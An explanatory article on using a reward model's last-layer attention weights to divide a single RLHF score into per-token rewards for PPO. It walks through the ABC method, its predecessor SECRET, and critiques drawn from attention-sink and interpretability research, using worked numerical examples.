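# Using a reward model's attention weights as per-token credit in PPO

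## How PPO learns from one score, and what attention weights are

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's judgements of its answers. The usual recipe, described in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), has three steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on written demonstrations. They then ask people to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the picks. Finally, they run a reinforcement learning algorithm that shifts the language model towards answers the reward model scores highly. The InstructGPT paper uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had tested on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). *Truncated Proximal Policy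 Optimization* (2025) still describes PPO as a default baseline for language models.

A reward model gives a whole answer one score, but PPO adjusts the language model token by token (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark), so it needs a way to decide how much of the score to credit to each token. One group of methods divides the score using the attention weights that the reward model computes while producing it. The defining example is Attention Based Credit (ABC), from Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

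Take the prompt "Is a whale a fish?" and the answer "No, it is a mammal."

### The score and its arbitrary zero

Reward models mostly rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, a 1952 method for turning paired comparisons into a ranking. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the two scores like this:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

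Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$ over the collected pairs. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) use this loss in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, their open reproduction of OpenAI's early work on summarisation.

Suppose the reward model gives "No, it is a mammal." a score of 2 and "Yes, it is a fish." a score of 0. Under the formula, the chance that a person prefers the first answer is σ(2), about 88%. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither this chance nor the loss, because the factor $e^{10}$ appears in every term of the fraction and cancels. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that even with enough comparisons, the estimated score converges to the true one only up to an additive constant. That constant can differ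 from prompt to prompt, since people only compare answers to the same prompt.

Huang and colleagues trained reward models of 2.8 billion parameters with the same settings and four random seeds. Validation accuracy barely changed between seeds (0.669, with a standard deviation of 0.003), while the average score was 0.9 with a standard deviation of 2.4. This is roughly what one would expect from a loss that does not depend on the overall level of the scores.

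Developers therefore set the zero point of the scores by hand. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) shifts the scores so that the reference summaries in the dataset average 0, and Huang and colleagues do the same by setting a bias term in the network's output.

The level that a given reward model ends up with is still not random. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled answers to many prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. They then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's average score, which they had estimated from separate answers. The second selection had lower human ratings for all six open reward models they tested, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, so the offsets carried some information about which prompts had drawn good answers. But the training objective does not guarantee any particular zero, which matters when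 dividing a score into pieces. A quarter of a score of 2 is 0.5, but if we subtract 3 from every score, which changes no preference, the same quarter becomes −0.25.

### One payment, at the last token

Reinforcement learning describes a task in terms of states, actions and rewards. In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and the next state is the old one with that token added. The policy is the language model, which turns each state into probabilities for the next token. An episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches the length limit. The whale answer has eight tokens, counting the comma, the full stop and the end marker, so it takes eight actions.

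The reward model scores only the finished text. In the usual setup, then, the reward $r_t$ at token $t$ is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T \\ \text{score} & t = T \end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the last token. This is the terminal reward. In the example the end marker collects 2 and the other seven tokens collect nothing.

It is odd to reward the end marker, because the word "No" decided the answer and the end marker contributed very little. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a question about whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, where "Yes" decides the answer but gets a reward of zero. Working out which actions deserve a delayed reward is called the credit assignment problem, a name that *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) traces to a 1961 paper by Minsky.

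Length makes it worse. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts a typical RLHF answer at around 500 tokens, and a solution to a hard competition mathematics problem at anything from 10,000 to more than 30,000. (The survey calls the RLHF score "dense", apparently because it is a graded number that comes with every answer. Chan and colleagues call the same arrangement sparse, because only one token gets paid. The second usage is the relevant one for ABC.)

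One way to avoid the problem is to treat the whole answer as a single action, a setup known as a contextual bandit. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses this setup, partly to avoid the extra machinery that PPO needs for token-wise updates. However, "No" and the comma then get no separate feedback.

### Return, critic and advantage

The return is the sum of all rewards in one answer. A token's reward-to-go is the sum of rewards from that token onward. It leaves out earlier rewards because the token cannot have caused them. A reward at one token therefore counts towards that token and every token before it. When the only reward comes at the end, all eight tokens of the whale answer, including the comma and "No", have a reward-to-go of 2.

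PPO separates them with a critic, a second network trained alongside the policy. The critic outputs $V(s_t)$, a prediction of the reward-to-go from state $s_t$, before the policy has chosen token $t$. PPO fits this prediction by squared error to the actual reward-to-go or an estimate of it. The advantage of token $t$ is the expected reward-to-go from $s_t$ given that token, minus the expected reward-to-go before the policy chose it. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

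Nobody knows the true advantage, so PPO estimates it. The usual estimator is generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which works backwards from the last token:

$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) + \gamma\lambda\,\hat{A}_{t+1}$$

Both $V$ and $\hat{A}$ are 0 past the end of the answer. The discount $\gamma$ is normally 1 for language models, so it drops out. The first three terms measure the surprise at this token, which is its reward plus the change in the critic's prediction. The last term adds a share λ of the surprises at later tokens.

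With λ = 1, the formula reduces to the reward-to-go minus the critic's prediction. Schulman and colleagues show that this training signal is noisy but unbiased, however inaccurate the critic is. With λ = 0, only the immediate surprise remains, which is much less noisy but biased whenever the critic is wrong. Most people choose a value in between, and Huang and colleagues use 0.95.

Suppose the policy initially answers the whale question correctly half the time, so the expected score is 1, and the choice of "No" or "Yes" determines the rest of the sentence. The table shows the formula's results for two critics, with λ = 0.95. One critic outputs 1 in every state. The other has learned that the expected score rises to 2 once the policy has written "No".

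| Token | Reward | Reward-to-go | Advantage, flat critic | Advantage, accurate critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 2 | 0.70 | 1 |
| , | 0 | 2 | 0.74 | 0 |
| it | 0 | 2 | 0.77 | 0 |
| is | 0 | 2 | 0.81 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 2 | 0.86 | 0 |
| mammal | 0 | 2 | 0.90 | 0 |
| . | 0 | 2 | 0.95 | 0 |
| end marker | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 |

The accurate critic solves the credit assignment problem without any change to the reward. The flat critic gives the deciding word the least credit. This error is mild over eight tokens, but the summaries in Huang and colleagues' experiments run to as many as 53 tokens, and at that length a flat critic would leave the first token with about 7% of the surprise at the end. At 500 tokens, the share falls below one part in a hundred billion. Real critics fall somewhere between the flat critic and the accurate one, and the dispute over per-token rewards is largely about how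 close they get to the accurate one.

The critic's estimates may not start out accurate. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and Huang and colleagues both start the critic as a copy of the reward model. The reward model's loss applies only at the end marker, so training has not shaped the copy's outputs for unfinished answers. In one sequence that Huang and colleagues print, the output is −4.87 at the first token, −1.83 at the last word, 0.24 at the question mark that follows it, and 0.65 at the end marker, the only position where it is a real score. The critic has to unlearn the earlier outputs during PPO.

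The arbitrary zero of the reward model's scores also affects PPO. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt adds the same constant to every return, and should not change the best policy. But the critic has to learn the overall level of the scores as well as the differences between them, and Wu and colleagues point out that PPO can therefore reach different results with two reward models that encode identical preferences. The zero also matters because many pipelines, including that of Huang and colleagues, give a fixed reward of −1 to any answer that never reaches an end marker, and whether that is a punishment depends on the other scores.

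One more reward belongs in the sum. If PPO chased the score alone, the policy could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers charge it for moving away from a reference model, usually the one from the first fine-tuning step. At each token they add

$$-\kappa\,\big[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big]$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the chosen token. This is the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. (Papers often write β for the weight κ, a letter that ABC uses for something else.) Huang and colleagues set the weight to 0.05. Because of the penalty the tokens before the last one rarely have a reward of exactly zero. But, as Chan and colleagues note, it contains no information about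 how to earn a better score.

PPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and the model is trained to increase the result. PPO clips the ratio, typically at 0.8 and 1.2, so that pushing a token's probability further than that in one round gains nothing. This limits the harm an error in the advantages can do in one round, though the harm can still accumulate over many rounds.

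### What an attention weight is

Most reward models are transformers of the same kind as the language model whose outputs they score. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position and updates all of them layer by layer. Attention is the step where positions exchange information.

A single attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update position $t$, it compares that position's query with the key of every position up to and including $t$ (in a decoder, the type of transformer that generates text from left to right, later positions are out of reach). The softmax function turns the comparisons into weights, and the head returns the weighted sum of the values:

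$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad z_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and $\alpha_{t,j}$ is the attention weight of position $t$ on position $j$. For each $t$, the weights are never negative and add up to one, so a larger weight on one token leaves less for the others.

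In the whale answer, suppose the comparisons at the end marker, ignoring the prompt, are 2 for "No", 2 for "mammal" and 0 for the other six tokens. The softmax then gives "No" and "mammal" weights of about 0.36 each and the rest about 0.05 each. The head's output also depends on the values. If the value vector at "mammal" were close to zero, that token would add almost nothing to the sum despite its weight of 0.36.

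Each layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own three matrices and therefore its own attention weights. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it computes 144 separate weights for how much the end marker attends to "No".

Each layer adds updates to the existing vectors, first from its attention heads and then from a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. By the last layer, the vector at "mammal" also contains information from "whale", "fish" and "No", which earlier layers mixed in. The vector at the end marker likewise contains everything the earlier layers added, and the last layer's heads can only add to that.

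To turn such a network into a reward model, developers remove the part that predicts the next token and put a linear layer in its place, which outputs a single number. They read that number at one position only, the last token of the answer:

$$r = w \cdot h_T + b$$

Here $h_T$ is the final vector at the last token, $w$ is a learned set of weights and $b$ is a bias that sets the score's zero point. The score is computed from $h_T$ alone, so "No" can affect it only if attention in some layer carries information from "No" to the last position. ABC divides the score among the answer's tokens using the last layer's attention weights from the last position to those tokens.

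## The case for attention as free token-level credit

Giving PPO rewards at more tokens usually requires extra labeling or training. Process supervision splits an answer into steps and collects human feedback on each step, which takes more detailed labels and a different reward model. Most methods from reinforcement learning outside language train an extra network to predict the reward, then divide the reward according to that network. Chan and colleagues argue that RLHF needs neither approach, because the reward model already computes an attention weight for every token in the answer before it outputs a score. Ordinary PPO never uses those weights.

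### The algorithm

ABC changes PPO training between scoring an answer and computing the advantages. The policy writes a full answer and the reward model scores it, as usual. While scoring, each head in the reward model's last layer computes attention weights from the last position to each token in the prompt and the answer. ABC averages these weights over the heads to get one number per token.

Some of that attention goes to the prompt. The policy did not choose the prompt's tokens, so there is no action there to reward. ABC therefore drops the prompt and rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to one. If $\alpha^{(h)}_{T,t}$ is the weight of the last position $T$ on token $t$ in head $h$, then token $t$ gets the share

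$$\bar\alpha_t = \frac{\sum_h \alpha^{(h)}_{T,t}}{\sum_{i}\sum_h \alpha^{(h)}_{T,i}}$$

where $i$ runs over the answer's tokens only.

Suppose the last position puts 0.60 of its attention on the prompt, and 0.02, 0.04, 0.20, 0.02 and 0.12 on the five tokens of a short answer. Dividing the answer weights by their sum, 0.40, gives shares of 0.05, 0.10, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.30. This discards the total attention on the answer, so an answer that drew 40% of the attention and one that drew 4% can end up with identical shares.

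The attention reward for a token is its share times the score. Chan and colleagues give two formulas for combining it with the terminal reward $r_t$. The first simply adds them:

$$\hat r_t = \bar\alpha_t \times \text{score} + r_t$$

The shares add up to one, so the attention rewards add up to the score. The terminal reward adds the score again, so the return is twice the score. If the weight on the KL penalty stays the same, the policy can then move further from the reference model before the penalty outweighs the gain.

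The second formula mixes the two parts with a weight β between 0 and 1:

$$\hat r_t = \beta\,(\bar\alpha_t \times \text{score}) + (1-\beta)\, r_t$$

Now the attention part adds up to β times the score and the terminal part to 1 − β times the score, so the return equals the score for any β. Setting β to 0 gives ordinary PPO, and setting it to 1 distributes the whole score according to attention. At β = 0.5, the two versions differ only in scale, because every reward is half what the first formula gives.

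PPO then runs as before, on the new rewards. No token's reward is available until the policy has finished the answer, but this causes no delay because PPO collects whole answers before it updates. However, an early token's reward now depends on what the policy wrote after it, which complicates the claim that ABC leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

### A five-token example

The question is again "Is a whale a fish?" and the answer is "Whales are mammals.", which has five tokens, counting the full stop and the end marker. In this example, the score is 2.0 and the shares are the ones above. I made up these numbers, and a real reward model could give very different ones.

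| Token | Share | Terminal reward only | Added (first formula) | Mixed, β = 0.5 | Mixed, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whales | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| are | 0.10 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| mammals | 0.50 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| . | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| end marker | 0.30 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.30 | 0.6 |
| Return | | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

At β = 0.5 the end marker still collects 1.30, which is 1.00 from the terminal reward and 0.30 from its own attention share.

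PPO evaluates each token using its reward-to-go, not just its own reward. At β = 1 the rewards-to-go are 2.0, 1.9, 1.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The first token's reward-to-go is 2.0, as under the terminal reward, and the difference is in the tokens after "mammals".

Suppose an untrained critic outputs 0 in every state and λ = 0.95. Under the terminal reward, the five advantages are about 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0. Under ABC with β = 1, they are about 1.8, 1.8, 1.6, 0.7 and 0.6, so most of the credit moves to "mammals" and the two words before it.

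PPO still can't learn from this one answer that "mammals" mattered more than "Whales". It needs other answers to compare with. Suppose the policy also writes "Whales are fish." and the reward model gives it a score of 0, so every attention reward in that answer is 0 whatever the weights are. Once the critic has learned from many such answers, "mammals" leads to more reward than the critic predicts and "fish" leads to less.

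The effect is much larger in long answers. Suppose a 500-token answer has a score of 2, its 100th token is the deciding word, and the critic is still blank. The terminal reward adds $2 \times 0.95^{400}$, or about 2.5 billionths, to the deciding word's advantage. If the word has a share of 0.10, ABC adds 0.2 at the word itself. That share is high for one token in 500, but even a share of 1/500 would add 0.004, more than a million times as much as the terminal reward.

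### Why attention, and why the last layer

In RLHF, the reward comes from a network that the developers trained and can inspect, whereas in most reinforcement learning it comes from a game or a physical environment and the algorithm receives only a number. Chan and colleagues argue that there is no reason to treat the reward network as a black box. They read its attention weights as a form of feature attribution, a measure of how much each part of the input contributed to the output. They reason that tokens more relevant to the score should receive a proportionally larger share of it.

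The argument assumes that if the last position attends strongly to a token, that token contributed a lot to the score. Chan and colleagues treat this as an insight and do not test it directly. Their experiments compare training runs, so they can show whether the rewards help but not whether they go to the right tokens.

The other reasons are practical. According to its abstract, ABC makes rewards denser "without incurring extra computational cost or requiring any additional modelling". It also needs no new labels. ABC changes only the rewards that PPO receives, so the demonstrations, the preference data, the reward model's training loss and PPO's own settings can stay the same. In principle, another reinforcement learning algorithm could replace PPO. The only firm requirement on the reward model's architecture is that it uses attention, as all transformers do.

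The change to the training software is correspondingly small. In the notes to their public code, Chan and colleagues describe their PPO implementation as a small update to TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for this kind of training. TRL's trainer took one number per answer, and theirs takes a list with one number per token. (The notes also warn that TRL changes quickly and that newer versions may break the code.)

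Getting the attention weights can take some extra computation. Chan and colleagues write only that the weights are "for the most part" already calculated, and many fast implementations of attention compute the weighted sum of values directly and never return the weights. A Hugging Face forum user working with the speech recognition model Whisper reports in *[Whisper] Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options* that the code for two faster versions of attention rejects requests for the weights. Someone who uses ABC with such an implementation has to run the last layer in the slower mode or recompute the weights. The extra computation should be minor, because ABC needs only one row of weights per head, from the last position in a single layer.

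Chan and colleagues use the last layer because they consider it the most relevant to the final prediction. This has some merit, since only that layer's feed-forward network and the linear layer that outputs the score come after its attention step. But they report no comparison with other layers, and ABC ignores those layers' weights, which make up 132 of the 144 on each token in the smallest GPT-2 model.

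Averaging over heads is a similar default. Chan and colleagues suggest that others could look further if certain heads or layers turn out to specialise in relevant tasks. The average hides any such specialisation, since two heads with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on "mammals" give the same result as two heads with 0.5 each, even if one head has nearly all the influence on the score.

Chan and colleagues add a proof that ABC leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and they report faster and steadier training.

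### SECRET, an earlier method for mazes

Using attention to divide up a reward predates ABC. *Self-Attentional Credit Assignment for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, Marinier and colleagues, 2020) did this for agents that move around mazes, with a method called SECRET. The goal was to use what an agent learns in one set of environments to speed up learning in another. The best route differs from maze to maze, but the link between cause and reward often stays the same, as when a key opens a door regardless of where the key is.

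Their main test environment is a grid with switches and prizes. A prize gives +1 if the agent has already activated every switch, and −1 if it hasn't. The switches themselves give no reward, so the benefit of stepping on one comes only many moves later, as with the word "No" in the whale answer.

In SECRET, Ferret and colleagues first record 40,000 episodes of random movement. They then train a small transformer, separate from the agent, to predict whether each step brought a positive, negative or zero reward from the observations and actions up to that point. They predict the sign because networks trained to predict the amount tended to settle on poor solutions. The transformer has one attention layer with one head. Whenever it correctly predicts a nonzero reward, they use its attention weights over the earlier steps as the credit for those steps.

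Ferret and colleagues also crop this transformer's observations to a 3×3 window around the agent. The full grid shows whether any switches remain, so a network that sees all of it can predict the reward from the current step alone. To predict the reward for a prize from the cropped view, the network has to attend to the earlier steps at which the agent activated the switches.

The second stage samples some episodes in a new maze and multiplies each reward by the attention weights on earlier steps. Averaging over the episodes gives each state $s$ a number $\varphi(s)$, the typical credit for moves into it. An agent that moves from $s$ to $s'$ then receives a reward of $\gamma\varphi(s') - \varphi(s)$ in addition to the maze's own reward. This is called potential-based reward shaping, and a 1999 theorem shows that it does not change which policies are optimal.

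Ferret and colleagues knew which moves had activated a switch, so they could check the attention weights against those moves. They counted a step as credited if its weight was above 0.2. On average, 96% of the credited steps activated a switch, and the credited steps covered 94% of all activations. Agents that received the extra reward learned faster in unseen mazes, larger mazes and mazes with reversed controls.

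ABC keeps SECRET's idea of assigning credit in proportion to attention but drops most of the rest. Chan and colleagues reuse the reward model, while Ferret and colleagues train a network only to assign credit. SECRET also averages over many episodes that pass through the same state, which is common in a small grid. In text generation, the state is all the text so far, and Chan and colleagues count $50257^{512}$ possible states for GPT-2 in their setup. The same state almost never recurs after the first few tokens, so ABC uses each answer's weights without averaging over episodes. SECRET's episodes may contain several rewards, so a step can get positive credit for one and negative credit for another, whereas ABC has only one score to divide.

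SECRET's accuracy is weak evidence for ABC. Ferret and colleagues achieved it with a one-layer network, where each attention weight refers to a single step, and they cropped the inputs so that the network could not predict rewards without the past. A reward model has many layers and receives the whole text. By the last layer, the vector at the end marker may already contain most of the information the model uses from "mammals". Human preferences between two paragraphs also have no equivalent of a known list of switches, so Chan and colleagues had no comparable ground truth to check the weights against.

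### Limits that Chan and colleagues concede

ABC requires the policy and the reward model to share a tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens, because the rewards have to line up with the policy's actions. Ordinary RLHF doesn't require this, because a developer can turn the finished answer back into text and retokenise it for the reward model. With ABC, if the policy writes "mammals" as one token and the reward model splits it into two, one could add the two rewards together. In the reverse case, there is no obvious way to split the single reward. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it harder to use publicly available reward models, and they call for a method that maps rewards between tokenisers. In their dialogue experiment, the 3-billion-parameter reward model and the 7-billion-parameter policy both come from the OpenLLaMA family.

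A more fundamental limit is that attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the score. If an answer contains a good sentence and a bad one and both draw attention, ABC rewards both or punishes both. *SCAR* (2025) makes the same objection and proposes a rival method based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among contributors. It also gives an example in which ABC assigns a lot of credit to the final full stop and almost none to earlier words that mattered. One example from a paper proposing a competing method is weak evidence of how often this happens.

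Chan and colleagues reply that an answer with both good and bad parts will score near 0, so its token rewards will be small and do little harm. I think this works only if a score of 0 means a middling answer. It does in their sentiment experiment, where the score is the difference between a classifier's outputs for "positive" and "negative", and 0 means that the two are equal. A reward model trained on human preferences has no such natural zero. The settings they list for their summarisation and dialogue experiments have score normalisation turned off, so any offset in the reward model's scores carries over into the token rewards.

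If we again subtract 3 from every score in the five-token example, "Whales are mammals." has a score of −1, and at β = 1 its token rewards are −0.05, −0.10, −0.50, −0.05 and −0.30. The reward for "mammals" falls from 1.0, the highest in the answer, to −0.50, the lowest. "Whales are fish." now has a score of −3. If "fish" has a share of only 0.10, its reward falls from 0 to −0.3, which is still higher than the reward for "mammals". The wrong answer still has the lower return, but part of the punishment falls on "Whales" and "are", which both answers share.

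Chan and colleagues suggest that other attribution methods could fix the sign problem, such as DeepLIFT, which separates positive from negative contributions to a network's output. DeepLIFT would need much more computation than reading off attention weights, especially with a large reward model.

Chan and colleagues also raise the risk of over-fitting to the reward model. ABC is meant to make scores easier to raise, so it could also make it easier for the policy to exploit the reward model's mistakes. They saw no more over-fitting with ABC than with ordinary PPO, but they say they have not explored the question fully. They mention training several reward models and using disagreement between them, perhaps even token by token, as a warning sign. ABC itself offers no protection, because with the mixed formula the token rewards always add up to the score, so if the score is wrong, ABC only spreads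 the mistake over more tokens.

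## The case that attention weights do not show what earned the score

ABC divides the score among tokens in proportion to their attention weights, but a token with a large weight does not necessarily contribute much to the score. Its contribution also depends on the value vector that the weight multiplies, and the last layer's attention is only one of the ways a token can affect the score.

### The score as a sum

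In the score $r = w \cdot h_T + b$, the final vector $h_T$ is a running total of what every layer added, so we can multiply $w$ into each part separately. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, built a software library for studying reward models around this fact. For the last layer alone it gives

$$r = b + w \cdot x_T + \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^{(h)}_{T,j}\, u^{(h)}_j + w \cdot m_T$$

Here $x_T$ is the vector at the last position as it enters the last layer, so $w \cdot x_T$ is the part of the score that the earlier layers contribute. The vector $m_T$ is what the last feed-forward network adds. The projected value $u^{(h)}_j$ is the amount, whether positive, negative or close to zero, that position $j$ would add to the score through head $h$ if its attention weight were 1. The head's output matrix maps the value vector at position $j$ back into the residual stream, and the dot product with $w$ turns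 the result into this single number.

Most transformers also rescale the final vector by an amount that depends on the vector itself before multiplying it by $w$. The equation is exact only if we hold that rescaling fixed for the given answer.

ABC keeps the weights $\alpha^{(h)}_{T,j}$, averaged over the heads, and drops $u$, $x_T$ and $m_T$.

### Weight and value

Suppose the answer to the whale question is "No, obviously." and the reward model penalizes the condescending tone. One head in the last layer divides its attention between the full stop and "obviously", and the score is 2. The numbers here are invented.

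| Token | Attention weight | Projected value | Contribution to the score | ABC reward, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| obviously | 0.1 | −3 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| . | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 1.8 |

The contribution of "obviously" is about 33 times as large as that of the full stop and has the opposite sign. Yet ABC gives the full stop nine times as much credit as "obviously", and it gives "obviously" a positive reward even though the word lowered the score. The rest of the score, about 2.29, came from the other terms in the equation, so this head's weights have no bearing on it.

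Averaging over heads adds another error. Suppose two heads each put half of their attention on "obviously", and its projected value is 2 in one head and −2 in the other. The contributions, 1 and −1, cancel, but the averaged weight is still 0.5, so ABC gives the word half of the score.

A developer could fix part of this by using the products $\alpha^{(h)}_{T,j} u^{(h)}_j$ instead of the weights. The products can be negative and need no extra pass through the network, but they would still cover only one term of the score.

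### What happens before the last layer

Suppose a head in layer 10 copies the content of "No" to the last position, making that content part of $x_T$. The later layers can use the copy, so no head in the last layer needs to attend to "No" again. ABC then gives the word almost no credit, even if it decided the score. *SCAR* also raises this objection, arguing that much of the processing behind the score happens in the intermediate layers.

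The vectors that the last layer attends to already mix information from several tokens. The vector at a full stop, for example, may summarise the whole sentence. A large weight on a position therefore doesn't mean that the token there mattered.

Nadaf measured how much of the score forms early in two open reward models of 32 layers each, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, using about 695 pairs of preferred and rejected answers from the benchmark RewardBench. After every layer, Nadaf multiplied the running total at the last position by $w$ and recorded the depth at which the gap between the two answers first reached half its final size. In Skywork this happened at about 90% of the depth on average, or around layer 29. In ArmoRM, which combines 19 separate objectives into its score, the averages ranged from 64% to 78%, depending on the type of question.

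The Skywork result partly supports Chan and colleagues' choice of the last layer, since much of the preference forms late. But the preference seems to form mostly in the feed-forward networks. Nadaf also computed the direct contribution of each of the 64 sublayers (a sublayer is one layer's attention step or its feed-forward network) and counted how often each ranked in the top ten. In Skywork, the three most frequent were always feed-forward networks from the last four layers. The last layer's attention, the only part that ABC reads, was not among the three most frequent for either model on any of the three question types compared.

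The last layer's attention may still affect the score indirectly. Its output is added to the running total that the last feed-forward network takes as input, so that network may turn information from the heads into score. The equation includes this contribution in $w \cdot m_T$. Because the feed-forward network is nonlinear, there is no simple way to divide its output among the tokens, and multiplying by the attention weights would be a guess.

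A direct contribution is also different from a causal effect, and Nadaf tested whether the two agree. Nadaf used activation patching on one preferred answer and one rejected answer, replacing a single sublayer's output in the preferred run with the same sublayer's output from the rejected run and recording how much the score changed. Nadaf repeated this for all 64 sublayers and correlated the ranking by patching effect with the ranking by direct contribution.

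| Type of question | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

If direct contributions predicted causal effects, these rank correlations would be close to 1. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward network had the largest direct contribution, at 5.60, but the first one had the largest patching effect, at 30.31. On the Skywork correctness pair, the largest patching effects came from attention in the middle of the network, at layers 11, 9 and 14 (counting from 0). We would expect this if attention moves the decisive information well before the last layer.

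Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy. The model can do without a late feed-forward network because parallel routes carry the same information, but nothing can replace an early layer. The mismatch may also have a simpler cause. Replacing the first layer's output changes much of the information about which words the answer contains, so every later layer is in effect processing a different text. A large effect from that replacement doesn't mean that the first layer evaluates the answer's quality.

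Nadaf acknowledges that each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, so the test rests on six cases. (There are three negative correlations out of six according to the paper's caption, but four in its table.) The test also ranks sublayers, while ABC needs a ranking of tokens. Still, the direct contributions that failed to predict causal effects here include the value vectors and the direction $w$, which ABC's weights leave out. It would be surprising if ABC's cruder measure predicted causal effects better.

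### Attention sinks

The full stop in the example resembles an attention sink, a token that receives a great deal of attention while carrying little content. Such sinks are common in transformers. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) stresses this mismatch and does not count tokens that draw heavy attention because they matter. For models that generate text from left to right, it lists the opening tokens, strong delimiters and tokens with little meaning among the typical sinks.

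The usual explanation of attention sinks starts from the softmax function, which forces each head's weights to add up to one. Suppose a head's queries match insults, and the head processes a polite 500-token answer. There are no insults to attend to, but the weights must still add up to one. If the query-key comparison gives 8 for one full stop and 0 for the other 499 tokens, the full stop gets 86% of the attention. If the full stop's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the running total, which is the right output for an answer without insults. If an insult with a comparison of 10 replaces one of the other tokens, the insult gets 86% and the full stop drops to 12%. The head works properly in both cases, but in the polite answer its attention weights don't show which words were good. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) traces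 this explanation to Xiao and colleagues, who described sinks in large language models in 2023 and suggested that models use them as a "no-op", an operation that does nothing.

The polite answer also illustrates a problem with dividing a score among tokens. Part of its score may come from the absence of insults, and no token in the answer corresponds to that.

Several findings fit the no-op account. Sinks appear even in sequences of random tokens, according to earlier work cited in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), so they do not depend on meaning. The same paper finds that in Llama-2-7B, the vector at the first token grows sharply in size at the layer where the sink appears. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that such large activations emerge abruptly within one layer and constrain attention in later layers. Most relevant to ABC, *One Token Is Enough*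 (2026) reports that sink tokens consistently have the smallest value vectors, in both ordinary and diffusion language models. The first half of the worked example has this same combination of a high weight and a tiny value vector.

However, *BOS Summary* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, cites recent work arguing that the sink at the first token holds global information that shapes the output. If the same were true of punctuation in a reward model, the last position might attend to a full stop because it holds a summary of the sentence. The full stop would then be useful, but the credit would still belong to the words it summarizes.

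The most common attention sink is the first token of the sequence. In a reward model, that token is part of the prompt, so ABC discards its weight. But if the prompt takes 98% of the attention and a comma in the answer takes 1%, the comma gets half of the score after ABC rescales the answer's weights.

Sinks inside the answer receive credit directly. The translation paper studied NLLB-200, a model for 200 languages, in which the sinks depend on the type of token instead of its position. The language marker receives heavy attention, and punctuation receives attention in proportion to how often it appears in the training text. The paper concludes that anyone who uses attention weights in further analysis should first filter them down to content words. ABC uses attention weights this way but filters out only the prompt. *Surgery* (2026) notes that a sink can sit anywhere in a sequence, and that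 heads differ greatly in how strongly they show one. Its example of a strong sink is a head in layer 32, the last layer, of Llama3-8B-Instruct, which is a chat model. Neither paper looked at a reward model.

The effect on training depends on where the sink sits:

- If the final full stop and the end marker take 90% of the shares, ABC pays 90% of the score at the last two positions. This is close to the terminal reward that ABC was meant to improve on.
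- If a comma near the start takes 80%, most of the score arrives there. With a score of 2, the tokens after the comma have at most 0.4 left between them, however much they contributed.

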